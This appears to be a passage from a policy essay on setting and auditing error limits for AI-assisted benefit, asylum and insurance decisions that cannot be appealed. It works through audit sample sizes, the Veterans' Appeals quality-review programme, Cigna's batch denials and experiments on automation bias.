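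The strict standard can increase wrongful denials. Suppose the tool gets 8% of denials wrong, leaving 80 people in 1,000 wrongly denied. If rejecting the tool would preserve the staff and the appeal, that number would fall to 70. If there will be no appeal either way, rejecting the tool would raise it to 100, so the agency should use the tool and keep trying to reach 7%. But the agency should not be able to relax its own limit by abolishing appeals one year and introducing the tool the next, so the tool should be compared with the system as it stood before appeals ended.

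### Should AI only have to match people?

Philosophers have had a similar debate about explanations. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because people overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes the argument that the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken because such AI is already at least as transparent as a human decision-maker.

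The second step looks weak if "transparent" is replaced with "accurate". Parity shows that the tool is no worse than the staff, but both might be too inaccurate for a decision that nobody can correct. Hasday describes the US Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members decide an estimated five cases per working day. In 2005, one federal appeals court complained that it had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40% of cases over the past year. A reversal rate is not an error rate, but it would be strange to treat the performance of such a body as good enough for a system whose decisions no court can review.

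Parity is also hard to establish. Hasday suggests assigning cases at random to human and AI judges at the same level and measuring how often higher judges agree with each. This assumes the higher judges are right, so a tool that learned to predict their mistakes would score well. He acknowledges that the method fails for a top court, which nobody reverses. It also fails for any other decision that can't be appealed. One of his proposals avoids this problem for the Board by creating a new panel to review a random set of decisions automatically. An operator could do the same for final decisions and correct the mistakes it finds.

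Human performance also changes once someone measures it. According to figures cited by Hasday, baseball umpires called 81.3% of pitches correctly in 2008, when pitch tracking began, and 92.4% about 15 years later. An operator that measures its staff once and keeps that baseline for a decade may be comparing its tool with a standard that people could easily beat by then.

### Should final decisions exclude AI altogether?

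In a 2023 report quoted by Hasday, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that machines can't fully replace judges because much can depend on "a shaking hand, a quivering voice" or a break in eye contact. Evans Cameron argues that such cues are worse than useless in a refugee interview, because an honest claimant may have more to fear than a liar, and describing real trauma can take more mental effort than repeating an invented story. Keeping people in charge so that they can read these cues might preserve a source of error.

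A better reason for a ban is that some mistakes are almost impossible to discover afterwards. After a removal, the operator may never learn what a summary left out, and so can't show that the tool is within any error limit. It seems right to exclude AI summaries from refusals like these until someone has measured their effect. A ban on all AI assistance would go too far, since it would also cover a search tool that finds a report supporting the claimant. If staff make more uncorrected mistakes than a properly tested tool, a permanent ban would not protect claimants.

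### Can speed justify less accuracy?

Delay also harms people with valid claims. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Mathews* that the cost of extra safeguards may come "out of the pockets of the deserving", because welfare budgets are limited.

Suppose 600 people have valid claims. Staff take a year to decide them and wrongly deny 30, while a tool takes a month and wrongly denies 60. If a year's wait counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful denial as 10, and both make the same number of wrongful grants, the staff cause 900 units of harm (600 from waiting and 300 from wrongful denials). The tool causes 650 (50 from waiting and 600 from wrongful denials), so it does less harm even though it is less accurate.

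The result reverses if a wrongful denial is more than about 18 times as bad as a year's wait. Wrongly denying someone a modest benefit payment might not be that bad, but wrongly returning someone to persecution surely is. Some people would also object to sparing 600 people a small loss each if 30 more people lose a great deal as a result, even when the total harm falls.

An operator can often avoid the choice by letting the tool approve claims quickly and sending every proposed denial to staff. In the example, 540 people would get their money within a month. Even if the other 60 waited a year and staff then wrongly denied half of them, the total would be 405. This works less well if the tool approves many claims it should refuse, because staff wouldn't check the approvals.

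### What the law requires

Legislators seldom specify an error rate. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes examining asylum claims, assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping arbitrators decide disputes, but not banning social media accounts. Providers will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Buyers will therefore have a figure to question, and should ask for separate rates of wrongful denials and wrongful grants.

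In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated reversal rates as relevant but not controlling, and did not say what rate would have been too high. Standards of proof are easier to express as numbers. US civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not, or above 50%. Kaplow notes that the stricter "clear and convincing" standard is sometimes loosely equated with 75%, which would treat wrongly accepting a claim as three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. But these figures set how sure a court must be in one case, and a court can apply them correctly without knowing how often it is wrong. The operator, or whoever buys or regulates the system, has to set the error limit.

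### Writing the limit

The error limit is the human baseline, measured by a random audit of the staff's decisions, minus the corrections that will be lost without appeals. For the benefits agency in the earlier examples, the limit is 70 wrongful denials per 1,000, which is the baseline of 100 minus 30 lost corrections. If there was never an appeal, the limit is the baseline, unless the harm is serious enough to make that number unacceptable.

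Next, the agency states how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful grant, publishes this ratio with the name of the official who approved it, and uses it to calculate the threshold for denial. If the ratio is ten to one, staff and software may deny a claim only if it is more than 91% likely to deserve denial. In the example of the 100 doubtful claims, this rule would reduce wrongful denials from 100 to 88, still well above 70. The remaining reduction of 18 would have to come from better accuracy, for example by completing files before anyone decides.

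The agency needs a separate limit on wrongful grants, and it has to be compatible with the threshold. If the agency approves 4,000 claims, 120 of them wrongly, its wrongful-grant rate is 3%. Granting the 100 doubtful claims would add 88 mistakes and raise the rate to about 5%. Staff can't meet both a 91% threshold and a 3% limit unless accuracy improves.

Each group that the system might treat differently also needs a limit. If the agency kept the old results, it would allow more mistakes against poorer people because they had rarely appealed. The simplest fair limit is the better-off group's 4.8% for both groups. This is 48 wrongful denials in 1,000, so it replaces the earlier limit of 70.

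Finally, the agency decides in advance what will make it stop using the system. It should stop if an audit shows that either kind of mistake has passed its limit, overall or for any group (the next section covers how much evidence that takes). It should also stop if anyone discovers that a single rule repeatedly produces wrongful denials, even if the overall error rate is still acceptable. A missed audit should also count, because otherwise the operator could keep the system running by skipping audits.

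When the agency writes down the limit, it should name a person who can stop the system without the approval of whoever benefits from its savings, and specify how pending claims will be handled if that happens. If the agency has dismissed the staff who used to decide claims, stopping the system would leave everyone waiting, and managers would be under pressure to keep using a system they know is faulty. The cost of using AI for decisions that nobody can appeal therefore includes keeping enough trained staff to take over.

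## Testing the system before use and checking it afterwards

An error limit is only useful if someone can tell whether the system stays within it. Where people can appeal, a tribunal re-decides at least some cases. Without appeals, the operator has to arrange for independent people to re-decide cases, before launch and for as long as the system is in use.

### Finding the right answer without an appeal

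Reviewers who re-decide a case need the full file and the power to ask for missing facts. They should not know what the AI or the first decision-maker concluded, because someone who has just read a confident refusal may look for reasons to agree with it. At least two reviewers should decide each case separately, so that the operator can measure how often they agree.

Two experts can agree on most cases and still disagree about which denials were wrong. Suppose each re-decides the same 200 denials and concludes that 20 were wrong. They agree on 180 cases, or 90%, but only 10 denials appear on both lists, so each expert has upheld half the denials the other rejected. If they had picked their 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement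 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In this example, both experts reject 5% of the denials and only one rejects a further 10%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. An agency with a limit of 7% can't tell whether it has met that limit. A third expert can settle the 20 disputed cases, but if the experts often split two to one, the agency should publish the range as well as the final figure.

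Many disputes will be over close cases, where the harm from a mistake depends on why the case is close. In *How Much of What Quality?*, the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw (1980) argued that mistakes in close disability cases do society relatively little harm, because the claimant either barely qualifies or barely falls short. This makes sense when the doubt is about how disabled someone is. But an asylum case may be close because there is little evidence, even though the claimant faces extreme danger if she is telling the truth.

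Experts can also agree and be wrong. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) that people may think an AI system is highly accurate when it only reproduces the average opinion of those who labelled the test data. Cases where the truth emerges later are a useful check on this, such as when a missing payslip turns up or the police establish that hackers controlled a banned account.

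These cases are not a random sample, though. People whose claims succeed tend to stay in contact with the agency, which may later discover that it should have refused them, while people it refused disappear from its records. The agency will therefore discover more wrongful grants than wrongful denials. An insurer could partly correct for this by approving a random sample of the nursing-home stays its tool would cut short and recording when those patients were fit to go home.

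### Testing the whole decision

Testing the AI output alone doesn't show how many decisions will be wrong, because staff may catch some of the tool's mistakes and may also ignore it when it is right. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI that flags errors in US food benefits before payment, notes that a human reviewer may fail to confirm or correct an error that the AI has correctly flagged. If a tool flags 90% of errors and reviewers act on 60% of those flags, the agency corrects only 54% of errors.

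The operator should assign cases at random to staff with and without the tool, and have reviewers judge the final decisions without knowing which group made them. Staff should work under their normal time pressure. Nobody should remove bad AI output first, as specialists did in the Home Office's pilot, unless someone will also remove it in live use.

The AI output still needs its own test, mainly to find omissions. Before seeing a summary, reviewers should list the facts in the full file that could change the outcome, then check whether the summary includes each one. They should count the results by case. Suppose 40 files contain 5 such facts each, and the summaries include 190 of the 200, or 95%. If the 10 missing facts come from 10 different files, a quarter of claimants have a summary that omits a fact that could change the outcome.

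### How many cases are enough

If a system gets a share *p* of cases wrong, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is about 5%. An operator that finds no errors in 300 random cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, an operator that finds no errors in *n* cases can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without errors.

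Showing that a serious error is rare enough can take a very large test. In the account-ban example, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 innocent accounts, and showing this would take about 33,000 innocent accounts without a single false flag. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss half, 300 apparently clean cases support only the claim that the error rate is under 2%.

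When reviewers find errors in a sample, they can estimate a range for the true error rate. Home Office specialists failed 45 of 203 live summaries, or 22%. If those summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate was probably between about 17% and 28%.

Comparing decisions made with and without AI takes more cases, because chance affects both groups. For a comparison with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs roughly:

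*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Rise in wrong decisions | Cases needed with AI | Cases needed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| From 6% to 12% | 350 | 350 |
| From 6% to 9% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| From 6% to 7% | 9,500 | 9,500 |

A small pilot can easily miss a doubling of wrong decisions. With 100 cases in each group, the chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12% is about 30%. The Home Office's summary pilot logged 95 cases without the tool, so its chance of detecting such a doubling would have been at most about 50%, even if reviewers had scored every case. When a pilot like this finds no significant difference, the operator has learned very little about safety.

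An operator can learn more from the same number of files by giving each one to two members of staff, one with the tool and one without. Differences between the files then cancel out, and reviewers can concentrate on the files where the two decisions differ. They should still check some files where the decisions agree, since both may be wrong.

### Groups, rewording and updates

Each group with its own error limit needs its own sample. If a test of 300 cases finds no errors, but only 30 of those cases involve people with irregular earnings, it supports an error rate below 1% overall but only below about 10% for that group.

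The operator can fix this by sampling more cases from small groups, but must then weight the results. Suppose 10% of denials involve irregular earnings, and reviewers check 300 of those and 300 of the rest. They find 20% wrong in the first group and 2% in the second. The plain average is 11%, but the true overall rate is about 3.8%, because the first group is only a tenth of all denials.

Rewording a file or running it several times can reveal that the system gives inconsistent answers, as in the experiments with legal questions described earlier. But an operator that runs each of 30 files 100 times without an error has still tested only 30 cases, and knows almost nothing about how the system handles files unlike those 30.

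Model updates can invalidate old results. An operator that collects 3,000 clean cases over a year, while its supplier changes the model six times, may have only 500 for each version. Those 500 cases support an error rate below 0.6%, while 3,000 cases on a single version would support one below 0.1%. Contracts should therefore forbid unannounced updates. Before accepting a new version, the operator should run it on a fixed set of files that the supplier has never seen and send every changed outcome to reviewers. The ICO points out that a system can become less accurate when the population it assesses changes, even if the model stays the same, so the operator should also add recent files to the set.

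### The case for measuring decisions instead of waiting for appeals

In the early 1970s, Mashaw argued that hearings and appeals alone could not keep mass benefit decisions accurate, and that agencies needed quality control. His work supported a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) starts from the fact that claimants often lack the money or help to appeal. ACUS recommended that agencies set accuracy standards, continuously measure their decisions against them, and use the results to correct faults. It also recommended that they find out how far a claimant's resources and access to representation affected the outcome.

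People still sometimes have to sue to get a faulty system examined. In Idaho, disabled people on Medicaid whose benefits were cut by 20–30% without explanation challenged the cuts in a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes the attorney Eppink, who told the US Senate that decades-long class actions by poor families "are not a viable plan for AI governance". The paper concludes that auditing should be part of ordinary procedure.

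Mashaw noticed early on that quality control can be biased. Reviewers who check only awards make staff more reluctant to grant claims, whether or not awards contain more mistakes. In one set of reviews from the late 1970s, federal reviewers found 20% more errors in state agencies' denials than in their awards. An operator that audits only approvals, because that is where it loses money, would therefore push its staff and software towards wrongful denials.

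### The Veterans' Appeals experiment

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans refused disability benefits, ran a programme much like a random audit. For nearly 15 years, a team of attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

Because the selection was random, the programme was also an experiment. If the reviews corrected mistakes, veterans should have appealed against the reviewed decisions less often, and the court above the Board should have overturned fewer of them. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on either. (The comparison could not detect a benefit that reached all cases equally, such as judges learning from the letters.)

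The researchers concluded that the programme had probably failed because of how it was designed. It was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate of 91% to 95% that the Board reported to Congress for over a decade, so recording more errors made the Board look worse. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that the team found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed against decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or returned three-quarters of them.

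The three-quarters figure is a reversal rate, which is not the same as an error rate. The court often sends a case back because the Board explained its decision badly, not because the veteran should have won. The one-sixth figure is more damaging because it compares two assessments of the same decisions. David Ames, who once ran the review team and co-wrote the study, says in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that the team's attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

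The sampling was sound, but the standard for counting errors was very lenient. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report to Congress by the US government's audit office, the Board still samples about 300 drafts a month. In the 2022 financial year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts decided under its newer procedure, or 8.1%, with a margin of error of just over one percentage point. They counted only errors they considered "undebatable".

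GAO also found that the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years examined and did not check whether judges corrected the mistakes that reviewers found. The Board later told GAO that judges must now reply in writing to each finding. The Board refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, arguing that such a study could threaten their independence.

### Software that checks every draft

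Software can check every decision, not just the sample covered by a random audit. The US Social Security Administration uses a tool called Insight to check draft disability decisions for about 30 kinds of problem. It extracts the findings from the draft, compares them with the agency's records and alerts staff to possible mistakes. For example, it can use the claimant's date of birth to check whether a rule cited in the draft applies at that age. Appeals staff have had the tool since late 2017 and hearing offices since late 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

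The agency's internal studies associate Insight with better work and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Glaze created the tool, and a co-author of the chapter helped run the office that developed it. The kind of check also matters, because a tool that compares a draft with basic case records can find a rule applied to the wrong age group but will probably miss a medical report that the draft never mentions.

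Insight only prompts a person to look again, so a false alert mostly wastes time. The same office built a model to predict which pending claims would succeed. It flagged about 10% of cases as likely awards, although only 2.5–3% usually received a fully favourable decision. Staff used the predictions only to decide which cases to take first, and judges didn't see them. A model this inaccurate could still be useful for ordering a queue, but no one should use it to refuse claims.

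AI can also flag cases for auditors, who will usually find more mistakes that way than by picking files at random. But it can only lead them to the kinds of error it can detect. The food-benefit simulation, for instance, assumes that AI can detect data-entry errors but not errors with certain other causes. An operator that audits only flagged cases could fix every data-entry error and never learn about the rest, so it should also audit a separate random sample to measure the error rate.

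### What a random audit can correct

The number of cases an operator should audit depends on whether it wants to measure mistakes or correct them. A random sample of 400 denials measures the error rate with nearly the same precision whether the agency made 20,000 denials or 2 million. But the share of mistakes that auditors can correct depends on the share of denials they examine. If they examine 1% of denials, they can directly correct at most 1% of the wrongful ones. To match an appeal system that corrects 30% of wrongful denials, auditors who spot nine in ten of the errors they review would have to re-decide a third of all denials.

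Audits are far more effective when an agency also reopens cases similar to the wrong denials they find. Suppose it makes 50,000 denials a year, 2,500 of them wrong, and that one faulty rule caused 1,000 of the errors. A random audit of 400 denials would find about 20 wrong ones, 8 of them caused by the faulty rule.

| What the agency does | Wrongful denials corrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
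| Corrects only the audited cases | 20 | 0.8% |
| Also reopens every case decided under the faulty rule | 1,012 | 40% |

If the agency reopens cases, the audit corrects more mistakes than the appeals in the earlier example. It leaves most of the other 1,500 mistakes uncorrected because they have no common cause. An audit of this size can also miss a rarer fault. If a rule wrongly denies 1 claim in 1,000, the 400 have only about a 1 in 3 chance of including any of those claims. The agency should therefore investigate complaints as well, even if it gives nobody a right to a new decision.

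Auditors who look only at denials will also miss bias in who gets investigated, as in Amsterdam's welfare trial. They need a random sample of the people the model passed over as well as those it flagged. They also need access to the agency's data and documents. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes external audits of an algorithm that DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, had used on student grants. DUO gave the auditors this access. They found that the algorithm was discriminatory, and the education minister apologised in 2024. Such public examples are fairly rare, because most audits of AI are internal.

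### When to audit, and who should do it

Auditing a decision before it takes effect delays some cases but prevents more harm. Mashaw illustrated this with hypothetical figures for 100,000 disability decisions a year. Suppose checking decisions after payments begin prevents errors in 1% of cases, checking them beforehand prevents errors in 2%, and benefits last 60 months. The later check would then allow 60,000 more months of wrong payments. If the earlier check holds back 5% of cases for three months, it adds at most 15,000 months of delay, so it is better unless a month's delay does four times as much harm as a month of wrong payment.

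The case for early audits is stronger when a decision is final, because a late audit may find a mistake that nobody can undo. The operator should hold the sampled denials and leave each claimant's position unchanged until the auditors have finished. For example, an asylum seeker would stay in the country, and a patient would keep their hospital bed.

The Veterans' Appeals programme shows why the auditors should not work for anyone whose performance they measure. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) recommends that reviewers face no pressure or career consequences from the people whose work they review. Title 38 of the US Code already requires independent quality review at the Veterans Benefits Administration, which makes the first decisions on veterans' claims. By 1980 Mashaw had come to doubt that courts were the best body to supervise quality control, and suggested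 giving the job to an expert agency outside the programmes it monitored.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that each US agency build its own capacity to evaluate AI, that GAO and inspectors general be able to audit from outside, and that a central office examine the systems with the greatest effect on people. This seems sensible, but the central office should also consider whether people can appeal when it decides which systems to examine first. A private company or arbitration provider could pay an outside auditor, as long as the auditor chooses the sample, decides what counts as an error and publishes the result without needing the client's approval.

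The auditors need testing too. Someone outside the audit team can slip in files with known mistakes and count how many the team catches. If the team catches only 60% of them and reports that 5% of denials are wrong, the true rate is probably nearer 8%.

### Compensation

When an audit uncovers a wrongful denial, the operator should pay what it owes, with interest, and cover losses the denial caused, such as a late-rent charge. But if the operator compensates only the people whose cases were audited, it has little financial reason to avoid mistakes. If the average wrongful denial costs the claimant $2,000 and auditors examine 1% of cases, the operator can expect to pay $20 per wrongful denial.

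Charging the operator for the estimated total loss could restore the incentive. If auditors estimate 2,500 wrongful denials at $2,000 each, the operator would pay $5 million, minus whatever it has already repaid. The money could fund more re-decisions, starting with the groups where auditors found the most mistakes. The charge might influence managers at a government agency less than those at a company, because the agency would be paying with public money.

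### How much evidence should suspend the system

An operator that suspends its system whenever the audited error rate exceeds the limit will often react to chance. With a limit of 4.8% and an audit of 400 denials, a system exactly at the limit would produce about 19 wrongful denials on average, and 20 or more nearly half the time. It would produce 28 or more in only about one audit in 30, and 11 or fewer about equally rarely. This gives three possible results:

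| Wrongful denials among 400 | What the operator can conclude | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | The system is probably within the limit | Continue |
| 12 to 27 | The audit does not settle it | Audit more cases, or suspend if the harm is irreversible |
| 28 or more | The system has probably passed the limit | Suspend automated denials and reopen affected cases |

The middle row covers a wide range, and a good system can fall within it. When people could be removed to danger, I think the doubt should count against the system, because the operator chose to use it and the claimant can't correct its mistakes. Where the agency can repay the money later, it can reasonably keep using the system for a short period while it audits more cases.

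This rule rewards operators for staying well below the limit. A tool that wrongly denies 2.4% of claims would get a clear pass from an audit of 400 denials about three times in four. A tool that wrongly denies 4% would also meet the limit, but the operator would have to audit about 3,700 denials for a similar chance of a clear pass.

Frequent audits can also raise false alarms. If an agency audits 400 denials every month, a system exactly at the limit has about a one in three chance of reaching 28 errors at least once in a year. The agency can reduce false alarms by combining several months, but it will then take longer to notice when the system gets worse. If staff can take over the decisions for a few weeks, a false alarm usually does less harm than a late detection.

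### The person outside the sample

If an agency audits 400 of 50,000 denials, a person wrongly refused has less than a 1% chance of having their case selected. Unless their case shares a fault that the auditors find, nothing changes for them, and they may never learn of the agency's mistake. ACUS states that quality assurance is not mainly for correcting individual decisions and gives nobody a way to challenge one.

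Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the *Mathews* test for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values that due process protects. An agency that replaced every appeal with an audit, even a well-run one, would be open to the same criticism. This is the weakness noted earlier in Huq's preference for audits over individual appeals.

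The operator could let people apply to join a second sample of cases to be re-decided. If 2,000 people apply and it can re-decide 500 cases, a lottery would give each applicant a one in four chance, without favouring those who can afford a lawyer. The operator would have to exclude these results from the error rate, because people who apply are not a random group. If it had the money to re-decide all 2,000 cases, it would be offering an appeal.

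## Making human review catch errors

An audit reaches only a few of the people a system wrongly refuses, but a human reviewer can look at every proposed denial before it takes effect. Whether this helps depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer catches and how many correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns.

### What a signature adds

Suppose an AI tool gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer catches a share *h* of those mistakes and wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct outputs. The share of decisions still wrong after review is:

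*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If the tool errs in 5% of cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, 2.95% of decisions are wrong after review. The table keeps the rate of wrong changes, *w*, at 1% and varies the catch rate for two tools.

| Mistakes the reviewer catches | Still wrong if the tool errs in 5% of cases | Still wrong if the tool errs in 1% of cases |
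|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 19% | 5% | 1.80% |
| 60% | 2.95% | 1.39% |
| 90% | 1.45% | 1.09% |

With the weaker tool, review has no net benefit at a catch rate of 19% and is harmful below that. With the better tool, review adds more mistakes than it removes in every row, and the reviewer would have to catch 99% of errors to break even. Review may still be worthwhile if the reviewer sees only proposed denials, because the added mistakes are then wrongful grants. At a 60% catch rate, the reviewer prevents 6 wrongful denials in 1,000 cases and creates about 10 wrongful grants, which is worthwhile if a wrongful denial is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful grant.

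Human review can replace appeals only if reviewers catch at least the share of wrongful denials that appeals used to correct. If a tool proposes 1,000 denials for the benefits agency and 100 are wrong, reviewers must catch 30 to make up for the lost appeals, and 52 to meet the stricter limit of 4.8%. If staff were already reviewing the tool's output when appeals existed, they must catch this many in addition to the errors they were already catching.

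### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A human signature can also do almost nothing to catch errors. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records from the US health insurer Cigna, whose PXDX system compares each diagnosis with a list of approved tests and flags mismatches. Company doctors sign the resulting denials in batches. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patient's file, so they could not have caught a mistake that only the file would reveal.

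Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. According to an OPB broadcast transcript, it also said a denial should not cost patients extra if they use in-network providers.

Patients can still end up with a bill. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, owed $350 after Cigna denied coverage for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

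Cost may explain why Cigna didn't review these claims more carefully. The company expected that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, a real review of each denial would have cost Cigna more than paying for the test.

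### What experiments show about reviewers

Reviewers with more time also miss mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's language models. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (a small standardised difference of −0.23).

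The combination of people and AI did well when the people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people alone scored 81%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, reviewers will grow less useful as tools surpass them, unless the reviewers have information the tools lack.

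A field experiment with real bail decisions found no benefit from AI advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation calculated from the person's age and criminal history. Seeing them did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. The judge overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown, but these overrides were not reliably correct. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. These are interim results from one county, but Dyevre's review *Man and Machine* (2026) also finds that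 AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

Later experiments tested how professionals respond when a language model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on average than the others. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop on them was about 28 points.

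In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 of 48 times (65%). This fell to 8 of 23 times (35%) when the physician thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer.

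That 65% is higher than the catch rate in the formula because it leaves out cases where the physician was also wrong. If physicians on their own would have correctly answered 70% of the questions the AI got wrong, they would catch about 45% of its mistakes (0.7 × 0.65). The true figure may be lower, since the questions the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average.

Some results look much better because they measure the harm from AI advice as a share of all observations, not just those where the AI was wrong. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist became less accurate by adopting the AI's error, which is 0.2% of all observations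 but 10% of the AI's mistakes. That is still a good result, and it suggests that specialists can resist most bad advice in a task they know well.

The most encouraging evidence for legal decisions comes from debt cases in Los Angeles, where courts often rule against people who never respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those using the tool were 6% more accurate and 26% faster on the average requirement than those without it, and they caught most of the tool's mistakes. They also noticed 17 of 18 cases where the creditor was asking for too much, compared with 11 for students working without the tool.

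The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court staff average four minutes. In a random sample of 92 real requests, the researchers found 6 with defects that should have prevented a judgment. People had signed off on these requests without AI, and the court had rejected none of the 6, so the tool could be a real improvement on current practice.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

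Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can make things worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies from around the world and found that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, although most research suggests people can't do so reliably. The policies make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and when it causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line official who signed off on its output rather than on the managers who bought it.

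Green would make an agency justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The Los Angeles trial suggests he was too pessimistic about what people can do with a well-designed tool. But it also supports his remedy, because before the court adopted anything, the researchers measured whether reviewers caught errors.

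### Designing a review that works

There is mixed evidence that asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's answer stops them from anchoring on it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult an AI either before or after recording their own assessment. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and the others scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did 8.9% better.

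The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors gained by following it, and the trial did not separate out the cases where it was wrong, which matter most when a decision is final. Recording the reviewer's first view also lets the operator count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer. But the operator loses most of the time the AI would have saved, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case unaided. The AI must also form its view independently. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the model's analysis followed the doctor's when it received the case and the doctor's answer together, even though it was told to ignore that answer at first.

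A reviewer can find what an AI summary has left out only by reading the source record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Exact quotations, as in the Los Angeles tool, make checking easier, but mainly for what the AI has included. Chanda's physicians also show that a source can make a wrong answer more convincing. Reviewers should therefore search the file for evidence against the proposed denial before they read the AI's reasons. As with the asylum summaries, this search could take up all the time the AI saves.

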